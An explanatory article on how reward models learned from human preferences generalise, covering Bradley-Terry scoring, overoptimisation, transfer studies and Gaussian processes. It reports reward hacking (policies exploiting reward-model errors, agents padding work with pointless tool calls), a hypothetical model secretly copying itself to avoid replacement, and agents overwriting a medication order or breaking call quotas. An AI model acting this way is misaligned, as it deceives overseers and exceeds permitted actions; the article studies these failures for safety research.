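# How learned models of human preference generalise beyond their labelled examples

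## How human judgements become a score for every behaviour

A reward model is a program, usually a language model with a new final layer, that gives an AI system's behaviour a numerical score. The score should be high if people would approve of the behaviour and low if they would not. Developers build reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive, and a language model in training produces far more text than any team of raters could read. They collect a limited set of judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores in place of the missing judgements while training the language model further. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

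A typical reward model learns from hundreds of thousands of human judgements, according to *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025). The model can then score any text, though people have judged only a tiny fraction of all possible text.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Models of human preference are trained on preference labels, which are recorded human judgements, usually that one of two responses to the same request is better. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes several ways of collecting them. Some products offer a thumbs up or down, some leaderboards use a five-point scale that allows ties, and raters for the early Claude models used an eight-point scale that forced them to favour one response. Almost everyone, he reports, then reduces the answer to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, so strong and slight preferences produce the same label.

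One reason to ask raters for comparisons instead of marks is that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two responses is better (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. It assumes that each response has a score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a rater picks one over the other:

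P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

L = − average of log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The original Bradley-Terry model fits a separate score for every item, so it cannot estimate a score for an item that nobody has compared. A reward model instead computes the score from the text. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A language model processes the request and response and produces a hidden state h, a long list of numbers that encodes the text. A linear head then multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get the score, r = w·h.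 Raters only compare answers to the same request, so each request strictly has its own Bradley-Terry model. The shared network combines these models into one, and all of the reward model's generalisation beyond its labels comes from this sharing.

In a toy example, the hidden state h has only two numbers and the weights are w = (0.5, 1). Response a has h = (2, 0.5) and so scores 1.5; response b has h = (1, 0) and scores 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model gives a 73% chance that a rater picks a. The rater does pick a, so the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31; it would have been 1.31 if the rater had picked b. One training step adds to w the difference between the two hidden states, (1, 0.5), multiplied by the 27% probability the model had given to b and by a step size, here 1. The new weights are about (0.77, 1.13), which widens the gap to 1.34 and raises the prediction to 79%.

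A response c that no rater has seen, with h = (3, −1), scored 0.5 before the step and scores 1.17 after it. Its gain of 0.67 is larger than the 0.61 gained by response a, which a person preferred. In practice, training usually changes the hidden states along with the weights, which makes the effect harder to trace, but each label still changes the scores of responses that no rater saw.

### The missing zero

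Adding 100 to the scores of both a and b leaves the gap between them at 1, so the predicted probability and the loss do not change. The same holds for any constant, and the constant can differ between requests because no label compares answers to different requests. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that, in general, a set of scores that reproduces the raters' preferences exactly is unique only up to an additive constant. No such set exists if, for example, the raters prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. With a linear head and fixed hidden states, each training step is proportional to the difference between the two responses' hidden states, so information common to both responses cancels out.

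The labels do not determine where zero lies, so researchers have to choose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shift each reward model's scores so that answers from the language model they start with average 0. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores of all the compared items to sum to zero. Hong and colleagues add a training penalty that pulls the sum of the scores in each batch of examples towards zero. Each method puts zero at or near the average of a different set of scores, and none puts it at the point where people would start to find a behaviour acceptable. If the starting model mostly gives bad answers, a score of 0 on Gao and colleagues' scale means a typical bad answer.

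The arbitrary zero point does not affect the choice between two answers to one request, but it matters when someone wants to set a score from outside, for instance to give 0 to any behaviour about which the labels are uninformative. A 0 is a heavy penalty if the labelled answers to that request score around +5, and a large bonus if they score around −5. A score can therefore be neutral only after someone has fixed the zero point. A developer also cannot read a single score as the probability that the response is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for any use that needs a probability, such as a safety filter.

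### Ways for a behaviour to be new

A behaviour is unfamiliar if it differs from everything in the labelled data in a respect that may matter to people. The mildest case is a new kind of request, such as a question about tenancy law when the raters compared answers about cooking and code. Hong and colleagues isolate this case by testing on unseen requests with answers from the same language models. They also do the reverse, keeping the requests but taking answers from models that contributed nothing to the training data. New sources of answers are hard to avoid in RLHF, since the training changes the language model. After optimisation, the responses may no longer resemble the ones the reward model learned from, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the standard problems.

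New kinds of action are a bigger jump from the labelled examples. An agent that uses tools for hours, editing files and sending messages, does things that have no counterpart in labels on chat answers. A label recording that one explanation of database backups is clearer than another is weak evidence about whether an agent may delete the backups to free disk space. Hong and colleagues' scheme does not cover such actions because it includes only text answers to prompts. Zhao states that the mathematics of preference objectives does not by itself solve tool-use risk or long-horizon agency. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) expect long-running agents to make the failures of reward models worse. This seems likely, but their experiments use single responses and so cannot show it.

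### Missing labels and disagreeing raters

A predicted probability of 50% can mean either that raters are evenly split or that the existing labels don't determine which answer they prefer. Suppose a thousand raters compare two answers and split evenly. Every reward model that fits the data will predict about 50% for that pair, and another thousand labels would not change that. Now suppose nobody has judged anything like the pair, and that among the reward models that fit the existing labels equally well, half predict 95% and half predict 5%. The average is again 50%, but a handful of labels could show which prediction is closer.

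Uncertainty that comes from missing data is called epistemic, and uncertainty that comes from disagreement or noise among raters is called aleatoric. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, gives the standard way to separate them. The total variance of a label is the sum of an epistemic part, which is the variance of the predicted probability across plausible models, and an aleatoric part, which is the average variance within each model. The total is 0.25 in both cases above. For the split raters, all of it comes from disagreement, while for the unjudged pair about 0.20 is epistemic. An ordinary reward model returns only one score per response, so its output cannot distinguish the two cases.

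The Bradley-Terry formula models all the noise among raters with the sigmoid and treats the score itself as a fixed, unknown function. Under that assumption, as *RewardUQ* notes, any uncertainty about the score is epistemic. Training the same model repeatedly can reveal this uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* trained a model ten times with the same data and settings and got a spread of scores for a single response. Part of that spread may be meaningless, because each run may settle on its own zero point. The spread in the gap between two responses' scores is a safer measure.

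Raters can disagree because their tastes differ. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it wordy. The same rater can also be reliable on some topics and erratic on others, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises as a problem for models that give each rater a single reliability figure. Lambert leaves open whether disagreement is noise or a signal about whose preferences count. If it is noise, more labels help. Aouad and colleagues simulated Bradley-Terry raters, whose randomness flipped 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the benefit of adding labels followed much the same curve as before. But more labels from the same raters do not correct a bias they share. If raters favour familiar formats without thinking about it, the fitted score absorbs that preference, according to *Attention Limited Reward Learning*.

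### Why optimisation leaves the labelled region

This matters mainly because developers use reward models to find or produce responses with high scores, not only to grade ordinary ones. That use changes which errors are important.

The simplest method, best-of-N, is to sample N responses from the language model and keep the one with the highest score. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers often add a penalty for straying from the reference policy, which is the language model as it was before this stage. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's, taken over the new model's outputs. The objective is then the average score minus (1/β) times the KL divergence. In the exact solution, each response's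 new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score). A constant added to every score cancels here too, but with β = 1, a response whose score is 3 points too high becomes about 20 times more likely, relative to the rest, than it should be.

Errors of that size are most likely where labels are scarce, and a search for high scores selects for them. In an invented example, true quality averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 on familiar responses and 3 on unfamiliar ones. The highest-scoring of 10 familiar responses has an average true quality of 1.5. With 100 responses, one of them unfamiliar, the average is about 2.1. With 1,000 responses, ten of them unfamiliar, the highest-scoring response is an unfamiliar one four times in five, and its average true quality drops to about 1.1. Its average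 score still rises, from 1.5 to 2.9 to 5.0, so someone tracking only the score would miss the drop in quality.

Gao and colleagues first established this pattern experimentally. Measuring true quality with human raters would have cost too much, so they used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies. The large model's score rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising, an effect they call overoptimisation. For best-of-N, the large model's score fits R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the one above), so true quality peaks at d = α/(2β). They fitted the formula on N up to 1,000, and it still held when they extended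 N to 60,000.

They attribute the fall in true quality mainly to responses drifting outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were better throughout the labelled set, for example, a proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Noise of the same size everywhere would make the gains smaller than the proxy predicts, but under their assumptions it would never turn them into losses. In their runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve true quality at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. They also note that a small, well-aimed change to a language model can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. The large reward model they used to measure true quality is a convenient substitute for human raters, who might not produce the same curve.

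More labels push the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller, so squaring the number of comparisons multiplies the gain by at most about 1.4. The data fit this well, but for the smallest proxies they fit a plain logarithm almost as well, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than that it follows this exact formula.

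The theory assumes that each response's quality is independent of the others', so a label gives information only about the two responses it compares, and a response outside the labelled set keeps the average it started with. In real reward models, as response c showed, shared features give such a response a score whether or not the labels justify one. Other methods, such as Gaussian processes, use a kernel to set how far each label's influence reaches and return to a default beyond that. A cautious developer might prefer to give unfamiliar behaviour a lower score. This leaves open what score a behaviour should receive when no label bears on it.

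## How well human labels transfer to new kinds of behaviour

Researchers measure how far human labels transfer by training a model on one kind of behaviour and testing it on another. Some test whether reward models rank unfamiliar behaviours correctly. Others test whether the policy, the model that acts after training, behaves well on unfamiliar tasks. The two results can differ. A policy may misbehave on a task even though a reward model would have given the misbehaviour a low score, because training never produced an example for the reward model to score.

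### New kinds of text

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, studied whether labels on tasks that people can check carry over to tasks that they can't. Nobody can test this directly, because the second group of tasks has no reliable labels. The researchers instead built 69 substitute tests, each with one set of examples for training and a different set for testing. For example, they trained on cooking questions and tested on maths, trained on easy puzzles and tested on hard ones, and trained on English answers and tested on Spanish ones. Their reward models pick which of two responses better follows an instruction, so guessing scores 50%. ChatGPT wrote at least part of most of the datasets. A student who checked samples from seven of the datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels.

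Most of the 69 shifts are simply large differences between training and test examples, and what models learned from the labels transferred surprisingly well. LLaMA-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, learned to judge answers to Python programming problems and then picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Training on easy visual puzzles gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones. Training on ordinary Python problems carried over almost completely to a version of Python with altered syntax.

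Results were much worse on the remaining shifts, which test for particular mistakes. In a simplified version of one test, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, with a note that a reply in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often gave the disobedient reply the higher score. They also gave higher scores to accurate answers when the instruction was to give an inaccurate one, and to answers that repeated common misconceptions.

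Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, partly explains both the successes and the failures. Clymer and colleagues compared their reward models with a rule that uses no labels and always picks the response with lower perplexity. The reward models tended to do well where the rule did, with a correlation of 0.7 across the shifts. LLaMA-30B made the same choice as the rule on 70% of test examples but the correct choice on only 66%. It got close to 100% on most of the test tasks when it was trained on them directly, so lack of ability doesn't explain the lower score.

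Clymer and colleagues doubt that the reward models learned to look for predictable text, although that rule is also right on most of the training examples (78% for the large shifts and 67% for the probing ones). If they had learned it, reward models trained on data where the rule works best should copy its mistakes most often, but the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that training picks up traits that are common in internet text, such as agreeableness, more easily than rare ones, though they say their evidence for this is weak. On either account, a good part of the transfer seems to come from what the language model learned before it was trained on human labels. This helps when people want the sort of response that is common on the internet, but misleads the reward model when they want something else.

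Larger models did better on the large shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones, and their mistakes overlapped more with those of the perplexity rule. Other training methods helped a little. Clymer and colleagues collected the 15 hardest shifts into a benchmark, on a scale where the perplexity rule scores 0% and full transfer would score about 48%. LoRA, the usual low-compute form of fine-tuning, scored 4%. Mass Mean Shift scored 12%. It judges a response by how far its hidden state lies along the direction from the average bad response to the average good one. Yet LoRA was more accurate, 94% to 86%, when training and test data were of the same kind, so accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to transfer. Even Mass Mean Shift did barely or no better than guessing on 6 of the 15 shifts.

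These are 2023 models judging short texts. Hong and colleagues have since tested new requests and new sources of answers separately, and other researchers have tested longer material. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, Long-RewardBench, on which many reward models got substantially worse as inputs grew longer. The paper's own benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, uses tasks that are less like chat, but it doesn't test whether newer reward models still track perplexity as closely as the 2023 models did.

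### Judging what agents do

Plan-RewardBench contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories, complete records of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. Both trajectories in a pair start from the same tools and user requests, and an evaluator has to pick the better one. The pairs cover planning, recovery from tool errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and requests that the available tools can't help with. About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary agent runs. Wang and colleagues inserted flaws into the rest, often a single small defect in an otherwise excellent run. They also controlled for length and formatting so that an evaluator couldn't succeed by judging appearance alone.

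A panel of AI judges supplied the labels by scoring each trajectory from 1 to 5, and Wang and colleagues discarded pairs whose order remained unclear. Two people then audited 291 pairs and agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.71 to 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that the comparisons make sense to people, but it doesn't measure how well people agree with the AI labels.

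Wang and colleagues tested three types of evaluator. Scalar reward models, the kind described so far, score each trajectory separately. Generative reward models read both trajectories, write a critique and pick the better one. General-purpose language models can do the same when prompted to act as judges. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy within each type, in per cent.

| Evaluator type | Average over all groups | Hard multi-turn planning | Safety refusal |
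|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models (6) | 52.8–69.2 | 49.1–66.2 | 49.0–58.5 |
| Generative reward models (3) | 65.0–66.5 | 58.8–62.1 | 56.6–62.4 |
| Language models as judges (12) | 50.7–70.0 | 36.2–68.8 | 40.7–84.8 |

The best scalar model, with 70 billion parameters, came within a point of the best judge, Qwen-Plus. Accuracy didn't depend only on size, since a scalar model with 27 billion parameters was close to guessing while one with 7 billion averaged 67%. On error recovery, the best scalar model matched the best judge at about 75%, perhaps because the error messages appear in the text. Scalar models did worst on safety refusals, but that group has only 51 pairs, so none of their scores there is distinguishable from chance. GPT-5 scored highest on refusals and Gemini 3 Flash on useless tools. Close relatives of both models were part of the labelling panel, which may have raised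 their scores.

Accuracy held fairly steady up to 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and fell sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. The language-model judges fell fastest, probably because they read two trajectories at once. Counting turns instead of tokens reverses the comparison. On trajectories of 31 turns or more, scalar models dropped to 52.0% while the judges were still at 65.8%. The turn figures are probably more reliable, because no trajectory in the benchmark reaches 30,000 tokens and the average is below 7,000 in every group, so very few pairs can total more than 32,000.

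Many of the errors involved giving credit for visible effort. Evaluators often scored an agent that made needless tool calls above one that simply answered the question, and they gave credit for retries that exactly repeated the failed call. When a user changed the request halfway through, weaker evaluators kept rewarding the original plan. A safety violation at the end of a long run of harmless steps often did not lower the agent's score. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent trained on such scores could raise them by padding its work with pointless calls.

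The scores are still somewhat useful for choosing among trajectories. Wang and colleagues sampled four trajectories per task from one agent on a separate test of tool use and had different evaluators choose among them. Random choice scored 49.3, and a perfect chooser would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, achieving nearly half of the possible gain over random choice, and a scalar reward model scored 52.1, achieving about a quarter. But choosing among four trajectories is very mild optimisation, so these results are weak evidence of how a policy would behave after training against the score for thousands of steps.

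The pairs are also difficult by design, so a score of 69% doesn't show how much of an evaluator's weakness comes from judging unfamiliar agent behaviour instead of chat. Measuring that would take an equally difficult set of chat pairs.

### Safe policies on new tasks

Three teams tested policies in 2026, using training signals from a teacher to imitate, AI evaluators and programmed checks rather than human labels. Their findings about transfer may well apply to human labels too, but only by analogy.

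In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) start from the common observation that agents that can carry out new tasks often can't do so safely. They argue that better training may not fix this, because the safe way to do a task depends on the task in a more complicated way than the quickest way does. For example, if a drone's target moves by a metre, the direct route barely changes, but a route that has to avoid a forbidden zone may switch from one side of the zone to the other.

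They prove a version of this for a simple control problem, in which a system evolves as

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + D·w(t).

Here x is the state of the system, u is the controller's action, w is a disturbance, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. The penalty at each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the first term penalises being away from the zero state and the second penalises acting. The matrix Q defines the task. An optimal controller has the form u = K(Q)·x, and the question is how K depends on Q. K_unsafe gives the best average result under random disturbances, while K_safe gives the best result under the worst disturbances of a limited total size.

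The Lipschitz constant of K, written Lip(K), is the largest ratio of the change in K to the change in Q over all pairs of tasks. When it is high, similar tasks can need very different controllers, and known tasks are a poor guide to new ones. The theorem states that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(K_unsafe),

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector and α, a number between 0 and 1, is high when the extreme values of A, B and R lie in the same direction. It assumes that ‖A‖ is well below 1, that the matrices are symmetric and commute with each other, and a further technical condition on α. The controller can match the teacher perfectly on every training task and the result still holds.

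Slutzky and colleagues stress that the factor in front can be arbitrarily large, but this happens only as ‖A‖ approaches zero, in systems whose current state barely affects the next one. Since α is at most 1 and the bracket is more than 2, the factor can't exceed 1 unless ‖A‖ is below one half. If B and R are identity matrices and α is 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖). This is 3.3 for ‖A‖ = 0.05 but 0.83 for ‖A‖ = 0.2, where the theorem no longer shows that safe control is the harder mapping. In simulations, the estimated ratio stayed above 1 even where the assumptions fail, which suggests that the pattern holds more widely than the proof shows.

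They then ran experiments in three settings. The first is the control problem itself. In the second, a small neural network steers a simulated quadcopter to a target while either avoiding forbidden zones or coping with disturbances. In the third, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters handles customer records by imitating GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's instructions include safety rules, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, in only one of two versions. The table shows how far the trained policy departs from its teacher, in units that differ between settings.

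| Setting | Teacher | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe (avoids zones) | 0.6 | 145 |
| | Safe (resists disturbances) | 0.7 | 194 |
| | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The error on new tasks rises more with the safe teacher in every setting, but the size of the gap varies. For the language model, the error rises by 57% with the safe teacher and 7% with the unsafe one, a clear gap but far smaller than the hundredfold difference in linear control. These figures measure how far a policy departs from its teacher rather than how much harm it does, and a policy can depart from a safe teacher without hurting anyone.

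Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, got a more encouraging result with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks come from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, where most requests are legitimate but risky. In one task, the user tells the agent to raise a patient's metformin dose without giving the new dose. Before safety training, one model guessed 1,500 mg and overwrote an existing order, but after training it asked for the dose.

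Plaut trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. The training data were pairs of trajectories that an AI evaluator had scored for safety. Plaut trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half, with a different AI evaluator scoring the tests. Safety rose a great deal on the unseen tasks. After a second round of training for helpfulness alone, 84% of the safety gain remained, measured against models trained only for helpfulness. When helpfulness training came first, hardly any of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training.

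The 84% measures how well safety lasts through further training, not how well it generalises to new tasks. The evidence for generalisation is the improvement on unseen tasks, which come from the same benchmark as the training tasks. No training setup produced a policy that was both very safe and very helpful, although the data included examples that were both, so much of what transferred may have been caution. Plaut also notes that the study covers one benchmark and one training method, and does not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

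Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested transfer to tasks that differed more from those used in training. Shen used reinforcement learning to train two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks with a quota of calls to an outside service, where exceeding the quota earned more reward than any permitted strategy. One version learned from the task reward alone. The other also lost a fixed amount of reward whenever a program detected a violation at any point in the run. Shen then tested both on 32 release tasks, in which the rules about evidence and approval change partway through. The version trained with the penalty finished the job without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the other.

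Transfer was weaker in other tests. When the release tasks also included changing permissions for an outside vendor, the advantage shrank to 10.9 percentage points. In another experiment, policies trained only on software validation were tested on resource allocation. There, the penalty reduced the share of runs with violations more rewarding than any permitted strategy from 45.2% to 27.4%.

The comparison somewhat overstates the penalty's benefit, because training on task reward alone makes a model worse at following rules. On quota tasks, the model completed 72.9% of runs safely before any training, 25.0% after training on task reward alone and 91.7% after training with the penalty. About 48 of the 67 points between the two trained versions therefore come from avoiding the harm done by task reward alone. The instructions also always stated the rules. Shen shows that a policy can learn to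 obey rules it can read, including new ones, but human labels often stand for preferences that nobody has written down.

These results can be reconciled. Asking before acting, or rereading the current rules before publishing, is a single habit that suits almost any task. In the terms of Slutzky and colleagues' theorem, the right behaviour hardly varies with the task, so a few examples generalise to many tasks. By contrast, flying around obstacles requires different behaviour for each target. If this reading is right, general caution learned in training should transfer to new tasks fairly well, but detailed judgement about particular risks should transfer badly. None of the three papers tests this directly.

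### From conversation to action

The biggest change in behaviour is from conversation to action. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that preference training on chat-style prompts repaired a misaligned model's behaviour in chat but not as an agent. This is evidence about a policy, and it doesn't show that a reward model would have scored the agent's misbehaviour wrongly, since training on chat prompts may never have produced any for it to score.

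Plaut's starting models show the same pattern. All four had been through their developers' safety training, yet one of the AI evaluators gave them only about 1.4 to 1.7 out of 3 for safety on ToolEmu. They usually acted at the first opportunity instead of finding out more. The same evaluator gave GPT-5 a 2.6, so the problem isn't universal, but we can't tell from a benchmark score what kind of training made the difference.

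In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a language model's good answers about what it would do in a described situation are weak evidence of good conduct, because the inputs, available actions, interaction with the environment and internal processing all differ when it acts as an agent. Their main target is safety tests that rely on such answers, but they think current alignment training has the same weakness. In one of their examples, a model is told that its developers will replace it tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would see a workspace full of lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about a new release, and would have to work out for itself what the email implied. It could also do many things besides answering yes or no. They call their case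 preliminary and the question open and empirical.

A preference label on a chat answer has much the same limitation. It records a rater's opinion of some text, so a reward model that learns from such labels is trained on no data about the cluttered workspace or the consequences of acting in it.

### Low error and high regret

Most of these tests report averages, but Clymer and colleagues note that a reward model used for training has to be good in the worst case, because the policy may learn to exploit its weak points. Lukas's *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* summarises a mathematical paper on this problem by Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others. The paper examines when a small average error on the training data guarantees a good policy.

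The paper's answer is based on regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. For a tolerated average error ε and a tolerated regret L, the paper calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on that distribution leads to a regret below L once a policy maximises the model's score. The distribution is unsafe if even one such model leads to a regret of L or more.

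Under the first theorem, a data distribution that gives every possible behaviour some probability, however small, is safe if the permitted error ε is small enough. But ε has to shrink with the probability of the rarest behaviour, and for a language model that probability is minute. If ε and L are fixed in advance, a distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and the behaviours it uses have very little probability in the data. A similar result holds when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, but the conditions are stricter, since the bad policy has to be the worst possible one and always give the same response in the same situation. If there are enough bad policies that use entirely different behaviours from one another, no data distribution is safe, because the probabilities have to add up to 1 and the behaviours of at least one of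 those policies must get too little.

For example, suppose a dangerous request has three possible answers: a refusal, a harmful answer in plain English, and the same harmful answer with every space replaced by a cat emoji, a rare style that Lukas uses as an illustration. The true reward is 1 for the refusal and 0 for the others. The three answers make up 50%, 49.99% and 0.01% of the training data. If a reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the emoji answer a 2, its average error is only 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002. Yet a policy that maximises its score always gives the emoji answer, so the policy's regret is 1. To rule this out, the average error would have to be below 0.0001, which is the probability of the emoji answer times the gap of 1 between its true reward and the refusal's.

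A KL penalty makes the failure harder to trigger but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a reference policy gives the three answers the same probabilities as the data, and we reweight them by e^score, as before with β = 1. With correct scores, refusals rise from 50% to 73%. Giving the emoji answer a score of 2 changes almost nothing. With a score of 12, the policy gives the emoji answer 90% of the time and refusals fall to about 7%, yet the average error is still only 0.0012. A rarer answer can do the same damage at a smaller average error, because the score it needs to dominate the policy's output grows with the logarithm of its rarity, while its weight in the average error shrinks in proportion to its probability.

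None of this shows that training would produce such a reward model. In 100,000 comparisons with these probabilities, about 20 would include the emoji answer, and the rater would prefer a refusal in about half of those. That might be enough to keep the emoji answer's score down. Lukas says that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that nobody yet knows how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. A real reward model might give the emoji answer 12, 0 or something in between, depending on how it extends the labels to answers they barely cover, and a low average error puts almost no limit on that.

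## How a Gaussian process returns to a neutral score

A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose builder specifies in advance what it predicts where there are no labels and how far each label's influence extends. These choices restrict the scores it gives to rare or unseen answers.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and here each function is one possible way to score every behaviour. The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), defines a Gaussian process by the property that the scores of any finite set of behaviours jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve or its equivalent in several dimensions. Two ingredients determine a Gaussian process completely, as the book's chapter *Regression* explains.

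The prior mean m(x) is the score expected for behaviour x before anyone has labelled anything. The kernel k(x, x′) is the prior covariance between the scores of two behaviours. When it is high, knowing one score lets you infer a lot about the other. The kernel of a behaviour with itself, k(x, x), is the prior variance of its score.

The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = v · exp(−|x − x′|² / (2ℓ²)).

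Here |x − x′| is the distance between the two behaviours in feature space, v is the prior variance and ℓ is the length scale. The kernel equals v at distance zero and falls to 61% of v at one length scale, 14% at two and 1% at three.

### From labels to a prediction

Suppose people have given numerical labels y to a set of behaviours X. The posterior mean, which is the predicted score of a new behaviour x, is

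m(x) + k(x,X)[K + s²I]⁻¹(y − m(X)),

and the posterior variance, which measures the remaining uncertainty about that score, is

k(x,x) − k(x,X)[K + s²I]⁻¹k(X,x).

The formula for the mean is easiest to read from right to left. The term y − m(X) is the gap between each label and the prior mean, so it is zero for a label that matches the prior mean. K is the table of kernel values between the labelled behaviours, s² is the noise variance of a label and I is the identity matrix. The inverse [K + s²I]⁻¹ gives less weight to labels that are noisy or that largely repeat one another. The term k(x,X) lists the kernel values between the new behaviour and each labelled one. Multiplying these terms gives a correction to m(x) that is a sum of bumps, one centred on each labelled behaviour. With a squared-exponential kernel every bump fades with distance, so the mean returns to m(x) far from all the labelled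 behaviours.

The first term is the prior variance, and the second subtracts the uncertainty that the labelled examples remove. The label values y don't appear in the formula, so the variance depends on which examples people labelled, not on the labels they gave.

In a worked example, a rater has labelled a single behaviour −1, the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. K is then the number 1, so [K + s²I]⁻¹ is 1/1.1. The predicted score for a new behaviour is −k/1.1 and the variance is 1 − k²/1.1, where k is the kernel value between the new behaviour and the labelled one. One length scale away from the labelled behaviour, k = e^(−1/2) = 0.607, which gives a mean of −0.55 and a variance of 0.67. At two length scales, k = e^(−2) = 0.135, and the mean and variance are −0.12 and 0.98. At three they are −0.01 and 1.00, almost exactly what they would be without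 the label.

The next example adds a second label of +1, two length scales from the first. The table gives the mean and then the variance at several positions along the line through the two labels.

| Position, in length scales | Only the −1 label | Both labels |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.12, 0.98 | −0.14, 0.98 |
| −1 | −0.55, 0.67 | −0.62, 0.66 |
| 0 (labelled −1) | −0.91, 0.09 | −0.90, 0.09 |
| 1 | −0.55, 0.67 | 0.00, 0.40 |
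| 2 (labelled +1) | −0.12, 0.98 | +0.90, 0.09 |
| 3 | −0.01, 1.00 | +0.62, 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.00, 1.00 | +0.14, 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.00, 1.00 | +0.01, 1.00 |

Halfway between the two labels, the predicted score is 0 because the labels cancel out. At position 5 it is also about 0, but because neither label has much influence there. Only the variance distinguishes the two cases, at 0.40 halfway between the labels and 1.00 at position 5. If the labels were six length scales apart, the score halfway between them would still be 0, but the variance would be 1.00 because that behaviour would also be far from both labels.

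The second label also lowers the score at position −1, from −0.55 to −0.62, although it is positive. Scores rise from the first label to the second, and smooth functions tend to continue such a slope for a short distance beyond the first label. This extrapolation is small and has faded by position −3, where the mean is −0.01.

Repeating a label does little to change the predictions for other behaviours. If a thousand raters all gave −1 to the first behaviour, its own variance would drop almost to zero. But one length scale away, the prediction would only move from −0.55 to −0.61, and the variance from 0.67 to 0.63. The kernel limits how far labels on the first behaviour can move either value.

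Disagreement between raters doesn't raise the posterior variance either. If one rater gives a behaviour −1 and another gives it +1, its mean is 0 and its variance is 0.05, lower than the 0.09 after a single label. The posterior variance is therefore a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A developer who estimates the noise variance, s², from the labels will get a higher value when raters disagree, but s² is separate from the posterior variance.

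### Setting the length scale

These distances are in length scales, so the choice of ℓ determines which behaviours count as unfamiliar. A behaviour at a distance of 1 from the −1 label, in the units of the features, has a predicted score of −0.12 if ℓ is 0.5, −0.55 if ℓ is 1 and −0.80 if ℓ is 2.

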